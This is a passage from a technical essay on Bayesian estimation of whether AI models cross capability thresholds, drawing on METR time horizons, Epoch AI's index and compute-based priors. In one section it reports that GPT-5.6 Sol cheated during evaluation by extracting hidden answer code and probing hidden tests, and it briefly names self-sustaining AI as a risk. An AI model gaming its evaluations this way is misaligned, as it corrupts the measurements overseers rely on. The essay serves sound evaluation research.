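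Human comparison data can be systematically wrong too. METR averages the times of successful human testers with the geometric mean, and the ordinary mean would make the times about 25% longer. METR's intervals don't account for such choices, because they come from bootstrapping, which repeats the calculation on random resamples of the data. The choices affect all models in much the same way, so they matter little for ranking models but a good deal for a threshold stated in hours.

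### Tests at their ceiling

A test can locate a model's capability only if it includes some tasks the model solves and some it doesn't. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's suite, which made it difficult to set an upper limit on the model's capability. METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

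Claude Mythos Preview also reached the limits of this suite. METR estimated that its 50% time horizon was "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. METR declined to give precise estimates above that length, and its November update added much longer tasks.

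At the ceiling, the likelihood no longer has a peak. Suppose that 57 is the highest score the evaluation can return. A model with a true capability of 57 has a 50% chance of getting it, a model at 60 has a 77% chance, and a model at 70 is almost certain to. The score rules out weak models but cannot distinguish between strong ones. The assessor must then replace the usual likelihood with the probability of scoring 57 *or more*. The table compares this with the other two ways of reading the score:

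| How the assessor reads a score of 57 | Prior mean 50 | Flat prior | Prior mean 62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate to 4 points | 6% | 23% | 33% |
| Low by 3 points, give or take 3 | 14% | 50% | 58% |
| The highest score possible | 26% | no answer | 79% |

A flat prior gives no answer in the last row because nothing limits how capable the model might be. The assessor has to supply an upper bound from elsewhere, and the result depends heavily on the bound they choose. Someone who only compares scores with the threshold would pass every model on this test, however capable, because no model can score 60.

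### When the treatment of cheating decides the result

In METR's published work, likelihoods disagree most widely for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard agent setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer, and in others it used intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

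METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gives Sol a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding those attempts raises the estimate to 71 hours and widens the interval to 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data. Counting the attempts as successes gives more than 270 hours, far beyond what the suite can measure. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

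Suppose a policy set its threshold at a time horizon of 40 hours. If we read the intervals roughly as posteriors from a flat prior, the probability that Sol exceeds the threshold is about 2.5% if cheating counts as failure and about 75% if the evaluators discard the attempts that involved it. If cheating counts as success, the estimate is nearly seven times the threshold. An assessor who changed only the prior would have to multiply the prior odds by more than a hundred to get from 2.5% to 75%. Few disagreements about priors are that large, so anyone auditing an assessment like this should probably check the scoring rules first.

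None of the three rules is obviously right. A model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting every cheating attempt as a failure probably underestimates the model, while counting every one as a success assumes that it always could have. A better likelihood would assign each cheating attempt some probability that the model would have succeeded honestly, and include the uncertainty about that probability, as Carobbi and Pennecchi do with an unknown instrument error. Evaluators could estimate the probability by closing the loopholes and running the same tasks again. How to count cheating also depends on which capability the threshold concerns. Extracting hidden code is no evidence that a model can do the research task it was set, but it may be quite good evidence that it can break into computer systems.

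To judge Sol's capability, METR relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models in software and research, and so did not believe that the model met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Because the measurement provided so little information, METR used what it already knew about the field much as a Bayesian would use a prior, though it did not state a prior distribution.

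## Priors built from predecessor models

The prior with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 6 has so far been an assumption. An assessor who has to justify it will probably start with results from similar evaluations of the developer's earlier models. Annex B of OIML's guide gives a method for turning such results into a prior.

In the annex, an inspector measures a sample of items from a production line and wants to know what to expect of the next one. The prior mean is the average of the measured values. The prior variance has two parts:

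u₀² = ũ² + s²

Here ũ is the standard uncertainty of each measurement, and s² is the variance of the measured values around their average. If the inspector picked one of the measured items at random, its true value would be uncertain because the items differ and because each measurement was imperfect. The inspector then uses a normal distribution with this mean and variance for the next item. Factories often use only s², which ignores measurement error.

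Suppose a developer's last four models scored 44, 48, 52 and 56, each with a standard uncertainty of 4 points. The scores have a mean of 50 and a variance (s²) of 20. Adding the measurement variance of 16 gives 36, so the prior has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 6. This is the same prior used so far, which gave a 6% probability of exceeding the threshold for a score of 57.

The recipe counts measurement error twice, which widens the prior. Measurement errors already contribute to the scatter of the four scores, and the recipe then adds ũ². The usual estimate of how much the true values vary would instead subtract the measurement variance from the scatter. With these scores, it would give a prior standard deviation of about 4 and an exceedance probability of about 1%.

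A more serious problem is that OIML assumes a process that is "stable and free of drift". The four models improved by 4 points each time, but the recipe ignores their order. If the developer had released them in the order 52, 44, 56, 48, the prior would be the same, and it would be quite reasonable. In the actual order, most people would expect the next model to score about 60.

### Modelling the step between releases

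Statisticians call a set of items exchangeable if shuffling their labels would not change an assessor's beliefs about them. Successive AI models are not exchangeable, because later ones are usually better. But the improvements from one release to the next may be roughly exchangeable, so an assessor can build the prior from those.

The new model's capability is then the last model's capability plus one more step. In the example, the prior mean is 56 + 4 = 60. If true steps vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the prior variance is 16 for the error in the last score plus 9 for the step, so the prior standard deviation is 5. A score of 57 now gives a posterior mean of 58.2 and an exceedance probability of 28%, compared with 6% under the original method, which used the same five scores.

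This still leaves out the uncertainty of the average step. The intermediate scores cancel when the assessor averages the steps, so the average, (56 − 44) / 3, depends only on the first and last scores. An error in the last score therefore affects both the forecast's starting point and the average step. Allowing for this uncertainty raises the prior's standard deviation from 5 to 6.5 and changes the exceedance probability only slightly, to 26%.

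Medical statisticians face a similar problem when they supplement a small trial with control groups from older trials. *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (Ohigashi, Murasaki and Gosho, 2026) reviews several solutions. One, the potential bias model, gives each older control group its own unknown difference from the current group and centres these differences on zero. With AI models, an assessor should centre them on the expected improvement instead.

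Priors built from predecessor models work best when capability grows in small, regular steps. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) suggests avoiding large jumps in capability between model generations as a possible safety standard. A developer that followed this standard would also make its models easier to predict.

### OpenAI's releases on Epoch AI's index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index, a single scale of general capability. In one edition of the index, five of OpenAI's releases had these scores: GPT-5 150.0, GPT-5.2 153.8, GPT-5.3 Codex 155.9, GPT-5.4 156.2 and GPT-5.5 158.6. The score rose by an average of 2.2 points from each of these releases to the next, with a standard deviation of 1.2. An assessor who added this average to GPT-5.5's score would have expected the next release to score about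 160.8.

The next release, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 161.1 in Epoch AI's edition of 1 September 2026, very close to the forecast. GPT-6 Astra followed, and Epoch AI put it at 167 in September (*GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Artificial Analysis (2026) treats Sol as Astra's predecessor, so this step was about 6 points, nearly three times the average step.

Whether an assessor could have predicted this depends on the reference class, the set of earlier models used to build the prior. For a hypothetical policy threshold of 165 on this index, the table shows what different reference classes, all taken from the September edition, would have implied for Astra before anyone evaluated it. The first four rows assume that the steps are normally distributed and treat their observed average and spread as exact.

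| Reference class | Average step | Scatter | Expected score | Probability above 165 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's standard releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, without GPT-5.1 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 163.3 | 5% |
| The same, with GPT-5.1 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 162.9 | 7% |
| Anthropic's Opus releases, 4 to 4.8, with the steps added to Sol's score | 2.9 | 1.9 | 164.0 | 30% |
| OpenAI's Pro versions, GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro | 3.8 | 0.7 | 165.5 | 77% |
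| GPT-4 to GPT-5, with the step added to GPT-5's score | 23.8 | unknown | 173.8 | unknown |

The probability ranges from 5% to 77% depending on the class, and an assessor could defend any of these classes in good faith. The standard releases were all updates within one generation, so they contain little information about how large the step to a new generation might be. The last row matches Astra's name best, but it consists of a single step, so it can't show how much such steps vary. Even point releases can bring big steps, since two of Anthropic's in the Opus row exceeded 5 points.

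Five steps are also a small sample. Allowing for this with a t-distribution raises the first probability from 5% to 12%, but doesn't help if the steps come from the wrong class. An assessor who can't decide between two classes could average their probabilities. Equal weights on the standard releases and the Pro versions would give 41%, which seems a fairer description of what anyone knew about Astra than 5% or 77%.

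These figures are approximate. Scores change between editions of the index. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 moved from 161.0 to 162.5 and Meta's Muse Spark from 154.6 to 152.6. Astra's score is more recent than the table of the other models' scores, so its step could differ from 6 by a point or two. Leaving out GPT-5.1, which scored slightly below GPT-5, makes OpenAI's progress look more regular than it was. The time between releases also varied from four weeks to four months. The smallest step followed the shortest gap and the largest followed the longest, which suggests that a trend over time might predict scores better than a count of releases.

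### Discounting a predecessor's results

When an evaluation returns a count of solved tasks, the assessor can feed the predecessor's results into the prior directly. But treating them as if the new model had produced them would give them too much weight. A power prior reduces it by raising the predecessor's likelihood to a power γ between 0 and 1:

prior(p) = C × initial prior(p) × likelihood(predecessor's results, given p)^γ

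The old results count fully when the power γ is 1 and not at all when it is 0. If there are several predecessors, each can have its own power, as Ohigashi and colleagues explain. An assessor could then give older models less weight.

For task counts, the power γ multiplies the numbers of solved and failed tasks. Suppose the predecessor solved 10 of 40 tasks. With a uniform initial prior and γ = 0.2, these results count as 2 solved and 6 failed tasks, which gives the Beta(3,7) prior from the earlier example. The new model solves 8 of 20 tasks, and the threshold is again a 50% success rate.

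| Power γ | Prior | Posterior | Exceedance probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Beta(1,1) | Beta(9,13) | 19% |
| 0.2 | Beta(3,7) | Beta(11,19) | 7% |
| 0.5 | Beta(6,16) | Beta(14,28) | 1.4% |
| 1 | Beta(11,31) | Beta(19,43) | 0.1% |

For normal distributions, raising the predecessor's likelihood to the power γ divides its variance by γ. At γ = 0.25, a predecessor's score with a standard deviation of 4 points is treated as having a standard deviation of 8 points.

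The mathematics does not determine the value of γ when an assessor fixes it in advance, and the table shows how much depends on that choice. Whatever the value of γ, the power prior also assumes that the old and new models share a success rate. Lowering γ weakens this assumption but does not account for the new model being better than its predecessor.

If earlier releases typically raised the success rate by 20 percentage points, the assessor can move the mean of the Beta(3,7) prior from 30% to 50% and keep its weight of ten tasks. This gives a Beta(5,5) prior and raises the probability that the new model exceeds the threshold from 7% to 23%. That is higher than the 19% from the uniform prior, even though the predecessor solved only a quarter of its tasks.

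### Errors that old and new scores share

Adding predecessors' scores cannot reduce an error that affects every score, and neither can repeating an evaluation. Suppose the developer has tested every model with the same weak tools, which lower each score by 3 points. The prior mean and the new score are then both 3 points too low, and so is any weighted average of them, however many predecessors the assessor includes.

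The earlier correction for weak tools added 3 points, with a standard uncertainty of 3, to the new score only. With the prior centred on 50, this gave an exceedance probability of 14%. If the same weakness affected the predecessors' scores, the assessor has to move the prior up as well. The posterior mean then rises from 54.8 to 57.8, the standard uncertainty grows from 3.3 to 4.5, and the exceedance probability becomes 32%. With the release-step prior centred on 60, the exceedance probability rises from 28% to 61%.

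The new score doesn't help detect an error it shares with the prior. If both are 3 points too low, they agree as well as if both were right. An assessor who takes this agreement as confirmation will be overconfident. Only a different kind of test, with better tools or other tasks, can provide information about the shared error.

A constant bias cancels when the assessor subtracts one model's score from the next, so the steps between models can be accurate even when the scores themselves are not. Epoch AI's index seems to behave this way. The 90% intervals in its September table correspond to standard uncertainties of 1.0 to 1.8 points for OpenAI's standard releases after GPT-5. If these errors were independent, the steps would scatter by about 2 points even if every true step were the same size. They scattered by only about 1 point. With five steps this could be luck, but it's more likely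 that much of the error affects neighbouring models in the same way.

The bias does not fully cancel if it changes between generations. An agent setup designed for one generation of models may hold the next one back more, in which case the measured step understates the improvement.

### Evidence on whether such priors help

There is little direct evidence on priors built from predecessor models. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (Ergun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry to a competition in which a program predicts whether an AI system will succeed on individual benchmark questions. The program gets at most 31 of the system's results on that benchmark. The entry uses a Beta prior with a weight of only two tasks. The prior mean comes from about 17.7 million public evaluation responses. It is the same system's average on other benchmarks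 where possible, and otherwise a global average of about 51%.

The competition measures accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. The entry averaged 0.188 across sample sizes from 0 to 31 results, about 25% lower than always predicting 50%.

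Nearly all of the gain came from the new results rather than the informative prior. Ergun and colleagues reran the method on 79 public pairs of systems and benchmarks. Its Brier score was 0.2003 with the prior mean from public data and 0.1996 with a prior mean of 50% for everything, so the millions of public responses made the predictions very slightly worse. Before using any results, the program had a Brier score of 0.253, which is also worse than always guessing 50%.

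Giving the prior the weight of 32 tasks instead of two worsened the Brier score further, to 0.229. With a weight of two, even a badly wrong prior mean made little difference after 31 results, when means from 10% to 90% gave Brier scores between 0.174 and 0.175.

Even a weak prior can matter for capability thresholds, because the exceedance probability depends on the tail of the distribution, whereas the Brier score depends on the average prediction. For the model that solved 8 of 20 tasks, a prior with a weight of two tasks gives an exceedance probability of about 11% if its mean is 10%, and about 30% if its mean is 90%. With a limit of 25%, the model would pass only under the first prior.

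The study also doesn't test predecessors as a source of priors. A system's average on unrelated benchmarks is a much cruder guide than the previous version's result on the same benchmark, and for 46 of the 79 pairs the study had to use the global average instead. Ergun and colleagues also used the public pairs repeatedly while developing the method, so they call the results exploratory.

*Don't Pass@k* argues that results from an older version of a model can serve as a prior for a newer one, as can results from a base model for a fine-tuned one, or from a full model for a compressed one. The evidence is a simulation with eight artificial models, each a set of 30 biased coins that stand for questions. The simulation perturbs each model at random to create an "update", then tries to rank the updated models from a limited number of trials. The perturbations changed the ranking in about 86% of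 cases, so the old results, though informative, were far from sufficient.

Including a few old trials in the prior improved the ranking when there were few new ones. With as many as 16 old trials per question, the prior helped at first but hurt the ranking as new results accumulated. How many old trials to include in practice is still an open question.

The simulated updates were as likely to make a model worse as better, so the simulation tested the kind of stable process that OIML assumes, which AI development is not. An outdated prior also does less harm when ranking models than when comparing a model with a threshold. If every model improved by the same amount, the old ranking would still be correct, but a prior built from the old results would make every model look less capable than it was.

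### Comparison with a safe model in the EU's code

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has a provision that works much like a prior from a predecessor. The chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. These providers normally have to bring in independent external evaluators. A provider can claim an exemption if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to another model that already complies with the code, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The comparison rests partly on benchmark performance. If a model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer", its provider also doesn't have to publish summaries of its safety documents, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's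 *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

In Bayesian terms, the reference model supplies the prior, and the benchmarks check that the new model belongs in the same class. This is sensible because if a provider makes only a small change to a well-studied model, a full external evaluation will probably reveal little, and evaluators could spend their time better elsewhere.

The difficulty is how to define "similarly". Suppose the reference model scored 50 and the new one scores 53, each with an independent standard error of 4 points. The 3-point difference then has a standard error of 5.7 points, so the new model could plausibly be anywhere from 8 points weaker to 14 points stronger. If "similar" only means that the benchmarks show no clear difference, then imprecise benchmarks make the exemption easier to get. A stricter rule would require the provider to show, with 95% probability, that the new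 model is at most 5 points more capable. With these errors and a flat prior, the new model would have to score about 4 points lower than the reference model. If the two scores shared some of their error, that part would cancel, and the new model could score higher and still qualify.

Similarity to the reference model also matters less than the reference's distance from the threshold. If the threshold is 60, a model 5 points more capable than its reference exceeds it when the reference is at 57, but is still far below it when the reference is at 45.

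Small differences can also add up if a model that qualified by comparison is allowed to serve as the reference for the next one. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, OpenAI's models gained an average of only 2.2 points per step on Epoch AI's index, not much more than the uncertainty of a single score. After four such steps, GPT-5.5 scored 8.6 points above GPT-5. A regulator could prevent this buildup by requiring providers to compare each new model with the last one that outsiders had fully evaluated.

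## Priors built from training compute and trends over time

An assessor can predict a new model's capability by fitting a line through the capabilities of earlier models, plotted against release date or training compute. Counting releases instead would treat an update after four weeks like one after four months. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is plotted on a logarithmic scale because capability tends to rise by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in compute.

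### From a fitted line to a prior

The line gives the prior mean. The prior's standard deviation comes from the prediction interval, which is the range where the next model is likely to fall:

u₀² = s² × (1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / S)

Here, s is the scatter of the n earlier models around the line, x is the new model's date (or log compute), x̄ is the average for the earlier models, and S is the sum of their squared distances from that average. The 1 in the brackets accounts for the scatter of individual models, the second term for uncertainty in the line's height, and the third for uncertainty in its slope. The third term grows as the forecast reaches further beyond the data.

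Suppose eight earlier models came out three months apart, and their scores scatter by 5 points around a rising trend line. The new model comes out three months after the last of them, when the line reaches 52 points. The formula then gives a prior standard deviation of 6.3 points. If the new model scores 57, accurate to 4 points as before, the probability that it exceeds the threshold is about 10%.

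Statistical software often draws a narrower band around a fitted line, the confidence interval, which leaves out the 1 and so covers only uncertainty about the line itself. Using it as the prior would give a standard deviation of 3.9 points and an exceedance probability of about 2%. The mistake gets worse with more data. With 80 earlier models over the same period, the line would be accurate to about 1.2 points. A prior that narrow would have more than ten times the weight of the evaluation and would practically rule out a capability above 60, even though individual models would still scatter by 5 points.

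Like the prior built from predecessor models, this one is a little too wide because of measurement error. If each earlier score has an error of 4 points, removing it reduces the scatter from 5 points to 3 (25 − 16 = 9). Replacing the 1 in the formula with 9/25 then gives a standard deviation of 4.9 points and an exceedance probability of about 5%. But this correction works only if the assessor knows the measurement error well.

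### Scaling laws and particular skills

The best-established trends in AI concern training loss, which is a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. One widely used formula, due to Hoffmann and colleagues, is:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), D is the amount of training text, and E is the error that remains however large the model becomes. Researchers estimate E and the other quantities from training runs of different sizes. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) note that such scaling laws hold over many orders of magnitude.

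Particular skills are harder to predict than loss. Loss is an average over a very large number of small predictions, so gains in different places even out, but a skill may depend on getting every step in a chain right. On a task with 20 such steps, a model succeeds 12% of the time when it is 90% reliable on each step, 36% at 95% and 82% at 99%. Modest, steady gains in reliability on each step therefore look like a sudden jump in success on the task. In their review of earlier work, Pimpale and colleagues report that Owen could use compute to predict average performance across a large collection of tasks, but not performance on individual tasks.

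An assessor can predict a model's general ability first, then use that to predict a particular skill. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto propose that a few underlying capabilities explain a model's results on many benchmarks. They hypothesise that families of models differ only in how efficiently they turn training compute into these capabilities. Pimpale and colleagues report that a single factor accounts for about 80% of the variation in benchmark scores. An assessor can therefore use models from many developers to learn how a specific skill rises with general capability, even if those developers' compute figures aren't comparable.

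The prior then has two sources of uncertainty:

u₀² = b² × u_g² + s²

Here u_g is the uncertainty in the new model's general capability, b is the average number of points the skill rises per point of general capability, and s is the scatter of the skill around that relationship. With u_g = 3, b = 1.5 and s = 4, the prior has a standard deviation of 6 points, the same as in the running example. Running general benchmarks on the new model might reduce u_g to 1 point, which would lower the prior's standard deviation to 4.3. It could not fall below 4, because models with equal general capability still differ in the skill.

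The spread of models around the trend line, s, may be the larger problem for dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of AI developers, warns that models can perform similarly on general tests even when one has improved in a narrow, risky field. A developer that trains a model specifically for cybersecurity work should expect it to lie above the trend line for general-purpose models.

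### Six forecasting routes and a backtest

Pimpale and colleagues tested how well such forecasts work. They used three methods to predict benchmark scores from either release date or training compute. The first fits an S-shaped curve directly to the scores. The other two use a straight line to predict a measure of general capability, then fit an S-shaped curve from that measure to the score. One measure is PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark results that explains most of the differences between models. The other is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

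The data covered 38 models and six benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by date into four groups, fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. They counted only errors for models at the frontier, meaning the best of their time or of their compute level. The typical errors (root mean square), in percentage points of benchmark score, were:

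| Route | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the benchmark | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The route from release date through PC-1 did best. Release date can predict better than compute because it also reflects better algorithms, but it has this advantage only for frontier models. When Pimpale and colleagues tested how well each quantity predicts the scores of all 38 models, including small ones, the date did worst, with an error of 14.6 points against 10.2 for compute. A small model released today is less capable than the best model released today, so an assessor shouldn't base its prior on the frontier's trend.

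An error of 8.2 points gives quite a strong prior. For a success rate near 50%, a Beta distribution with that standard deviation has as much weight as results from about 36 tasks, more than the 20-task evaluation used earlier. But some of the test periods were only two months long, so the backtest provides little evidence about forecasts a year ahead, and those forecasts deserve less weight.

For their forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used release date to predict Elo ratings, and Elo ratings to predict benchmark scores, because Elo ratings are public while developers no longer publish training compute for most frontier models. They predicted that in January 2026 the best models would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, with a simple agent setup and 87% with the best setup available. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, solved about 81% according to Anthropic.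 The higher forecast was about six points too high, which is within the typical error of the backtest. Part of the gap could come from assuming that a model can reach 100%, since METR observes that the last unsolved tasks on a benchmark are often broken or unfair.

The 33-point difference between the two forecasts comes from elicitation, the effort put into drawing out a model's capabilities. In the data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks with the simple setup and 62% with the best public one. An assessor who takes a prior from published high scores and then tests the new model with a simple setup would be comparing two different quantities.

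Forecasts of when a model will reach a given level can be extremely uncertain. For RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research, Pimpale and colleagues expected models to match the expert baseline around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. They fitted all their forecasts mostly to models from before the shift to "reasoning" models, which use much more computation when answering, and they expected that shift to make progress faster than forecast.

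### The trend in Epoch AI's index and GPT-6 Astra

Estimates based on the release steps in Epoch AI's index put the chance that GPT-6 Astra would score above 165 at anywhere from 5% to 77%. A time trend would have predicted its score fairly well. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best score on its index rises by about 15 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so the trend predicts about 166 for September 2026, when Astra scored 167.

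But one accurate forecast is weak support for a method, and this one depended on the starting point. On the same line from GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol should have scored about 163 in late June 2026, but it scored 161.1. An assessor who started from Sol's score and added ten weeks of progress would have expected 164 for Astra. If models scatter around the forecast by 2 points, the probability that Astra exceeds 165 is about 70% when starting from GPT-5 and about 30% when starting from Sol.

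The two starting points reflect different beliefs about why a model falls short of a trend. If Sol was below the line for reasons particular to that release, the next model should return to it. If OpenAI had slowed down, the shortfall should persist. Astra's score fits the first belief better, but nobody could have known this from Sol's score alone. Averaging the two forecasts would have given 50%.

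### How far back to fit the line

The assessor also has to decide which models to include. METR's 50% time horizon has grown roughly exponentially, so its trend is roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and the slope gives the doubling time. In January, METR (2026) published doubling times for three periods and two versions of its task suite. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes on the old tasks and 320 minutes on the new ones. The table projects that horizon a year forward under each trend.

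| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Horizon a year later | Doubling time, new tasks | Horizon a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 18 hours | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 22 hours | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 49 hours | 89 days | 92 hours |

On the new tasks, the forecasts differ almost fivefold. Suppose a policy set its threshold at 40 hours, and a forecast a year ahead could be off by a factor of two (one standard deviation) in either direction. Before any evaluation, the chance that a model on the trend would exceed the threshold is about 15% using all the data, 45% using the data since 2023 and 88% using the data since 2024.

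The usual error bars don't account for the choice of period. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which corresponds to a horizon of 26 to 57 hours a year later. The forecasts from the other two periods fall outside that range. METR gives no interval for the 89-day doubling time.

The new tasks also had a large effect. They lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper because it now starts lower and ends higher. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different quantities.

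Fitting a trend to a long period uses more data but assumes that the pace of progress has been constant. A short period allows for a change of pace, but a few unusual models can skew the trend. Some evidence favours the shorter period. In March 2025 METR reported that horizons were doubling about every seven months, and discussed a more recent trend of about four months. According to METR, horizons grew about sixfold over the next nine months, exceeding both the 2.4 times implied by the seven-month trend and the 4.8 times implied by the four-month trend.

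The fastest trend isn't always best. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR evaluated in November 2025, fell between the two trends' predictions and was compatible with both. Later data haven't confirmed a general speed-up beyond the 2023 trend. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, with measurements up to April 2026, gives METR's fitted doubling times as about 129 days since 2023 and 188 days overall. An assessor without a strong reason to prefer one period could average the three probabilities, which gives about 49% for the 40-hour threshold.

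Errors in the starting point matter less for long forecasts than errors in the slope. In March, METR (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to about 7 without the publicly available tasks. On the 89-day trend, that difference delays the forecast by only about two months. METR also corrected a modelling mistake that month, lowering recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The January values for Opus 4.5 predate this correction, so the forecasts in the table are probably somewhat high.

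Forecasters must also choose the shape of the curve. An exponential fitted METR's data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which accelerates towards infinity at a fixed date. METR didn't use a logistic curve, which levels off, because it had seen no sign of a slowdown. Without such a sign, small differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

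Anthropic's measure of acceleration has a similar problem. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, from a third-party summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, explains that Anthropic splits its internal version of the index at an earlier model, fits a line to each part and divides the later slope by the earlier one. The summary's *Overview* gives ratios from 1.86 to 4.3 depending on the split, so progress sped up in every case, but by very different amounts.

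### The limits of compute as a predictor

One advantage of compute over release date is that a developer usually knows it before training begins, so the developer could form a prior and plan its safeguards before the model exists. A prior based only on release date would also be the same for a small training run and a huge one in the same month.

But compute has become a less reliable guide. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released about five months earlier. A capability trend fitted to total training compute would therefore have placed GPT-5 below GPT-4.5. As a possible explanation, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) argues that GPT-5 probably isn't built on a substantially better pretrained model (the product of the first, general stage of training on text). OpenAI may have expected better returns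 from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

Pimpale and colleagues measure only pretraining compute. Their measure adjusts for the common practice of training small models on unusually large amounts of text, but it leaves out reinforcement learning and the compute used when a model runs. An assessor could add these, but an operation in reinforcement learning need not improve a skill as much as one in pretraining, so the regression would need a separate slope for each kind of compute. There are few frontier models from which to estimate those slopes.

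No public compute estimates seem to exist for the closed frontier models of 2026, so only their developers can build a prior from compute, and outsiders can't check it.

### Compute as a trigger for new tests

Developers have also used compute to decide when to test models again. Their early policies relied on effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. A training method that gets the same result from half the operations doubles effective compute. In 2023, OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework called for new evaluations after every twofold increase in effective compute, and Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy called for them after every fourfold increase. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, set a goal of evaluating models after every sixfold increase. All three have since rewritten these policies, so the figures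 may not describe current commitments.

A trigger of this kind relies on a prior assumption that a model can't move from clearly below the threshold to above it between two tests. Suppose each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 10 points on the invented scale. A twofold increase then adds 3 points, a fourfold increase 6 and a sixfold increase almost 8. A model that scored 53.4, the highest passing score with a flat prior and a 5% limit, could be expected to reach about 56, 59 or 61 before the next test. The sixfold trigger would probably come too late. A developer could solve this by tightening the trigger as its models approach the threshold.

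The Frontier Model Forum described looser practices in April 2025. Some developers let models below a set compute level skip the full assessment, unless they have specialised training, such as on biological sequences. For larger training runs, staff consider expected compute, major algorithm changes and whether the model will be a flagship product. Some developers also track simple indicators during training, such as benchmark scores or perplexity, and investigate if the model departs from the pattern of earlier generations. The Forum cautions that nobody can yet reliably infer real-world capabilities from benchmark gains.

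### Using a trend to vouch for future models

METR has used a trend to argue that models not yet built would stay below a dangerous level. In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated how capable OpenAI's models might become over the next six months and considered two dangers: AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold, and AI that can obtain computing resources and keep itself running without human help. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

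METR resampled its data many times. For each sample, it estimated a growth rate for OpenAI's models and a horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, then projected the horizon forward at that rate. It started each projection 60 days early, in case OpenAI had already had an equally capable model internally. For each future date, it took the value that only 2.5% of the projections exceeded, which was 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026. METR believed that most reasonable versions of the calculation would give a horizon below 20 hours, and that such a horizon would still be too low for either danger.

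The bound seems to have held for OpenAI's models. In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of 11.3 hours under METR's normal rule for cheating, though its horizon was far above the bound under the other two rules. The calculation covered only OpenAI, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exceeded the bound that spring with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

The 2.5% also applies only if the trend continues, and METR said it couldn't rule out a break, for example from a new algorithm or an unusually large increase in compute. If the chance of a break within six months is 10%, and half of all breaks would put a model past the bound, the total probability of passing it is about 7%. Most of that comes from the breaks, so a more precise estimate of the growth rate would hardly reduce the total.

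METR relied on information from OpenAI to judge whether a break was likely. OpenAI said the model's measured capabilities were consistent with the growth in its effective training compute, and shared confidential information about the assumptions behind the 20-hour limit. METR did not independently verify these statements.

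## The risk for one model and the average risk of the rule

Most of the probabilities so far describe one model whose score the assessor already has. A regulator who writes a rule, such as "pass every model that scores 60 or less", has no score yet and needs to know how often the rule will give the wrong result.

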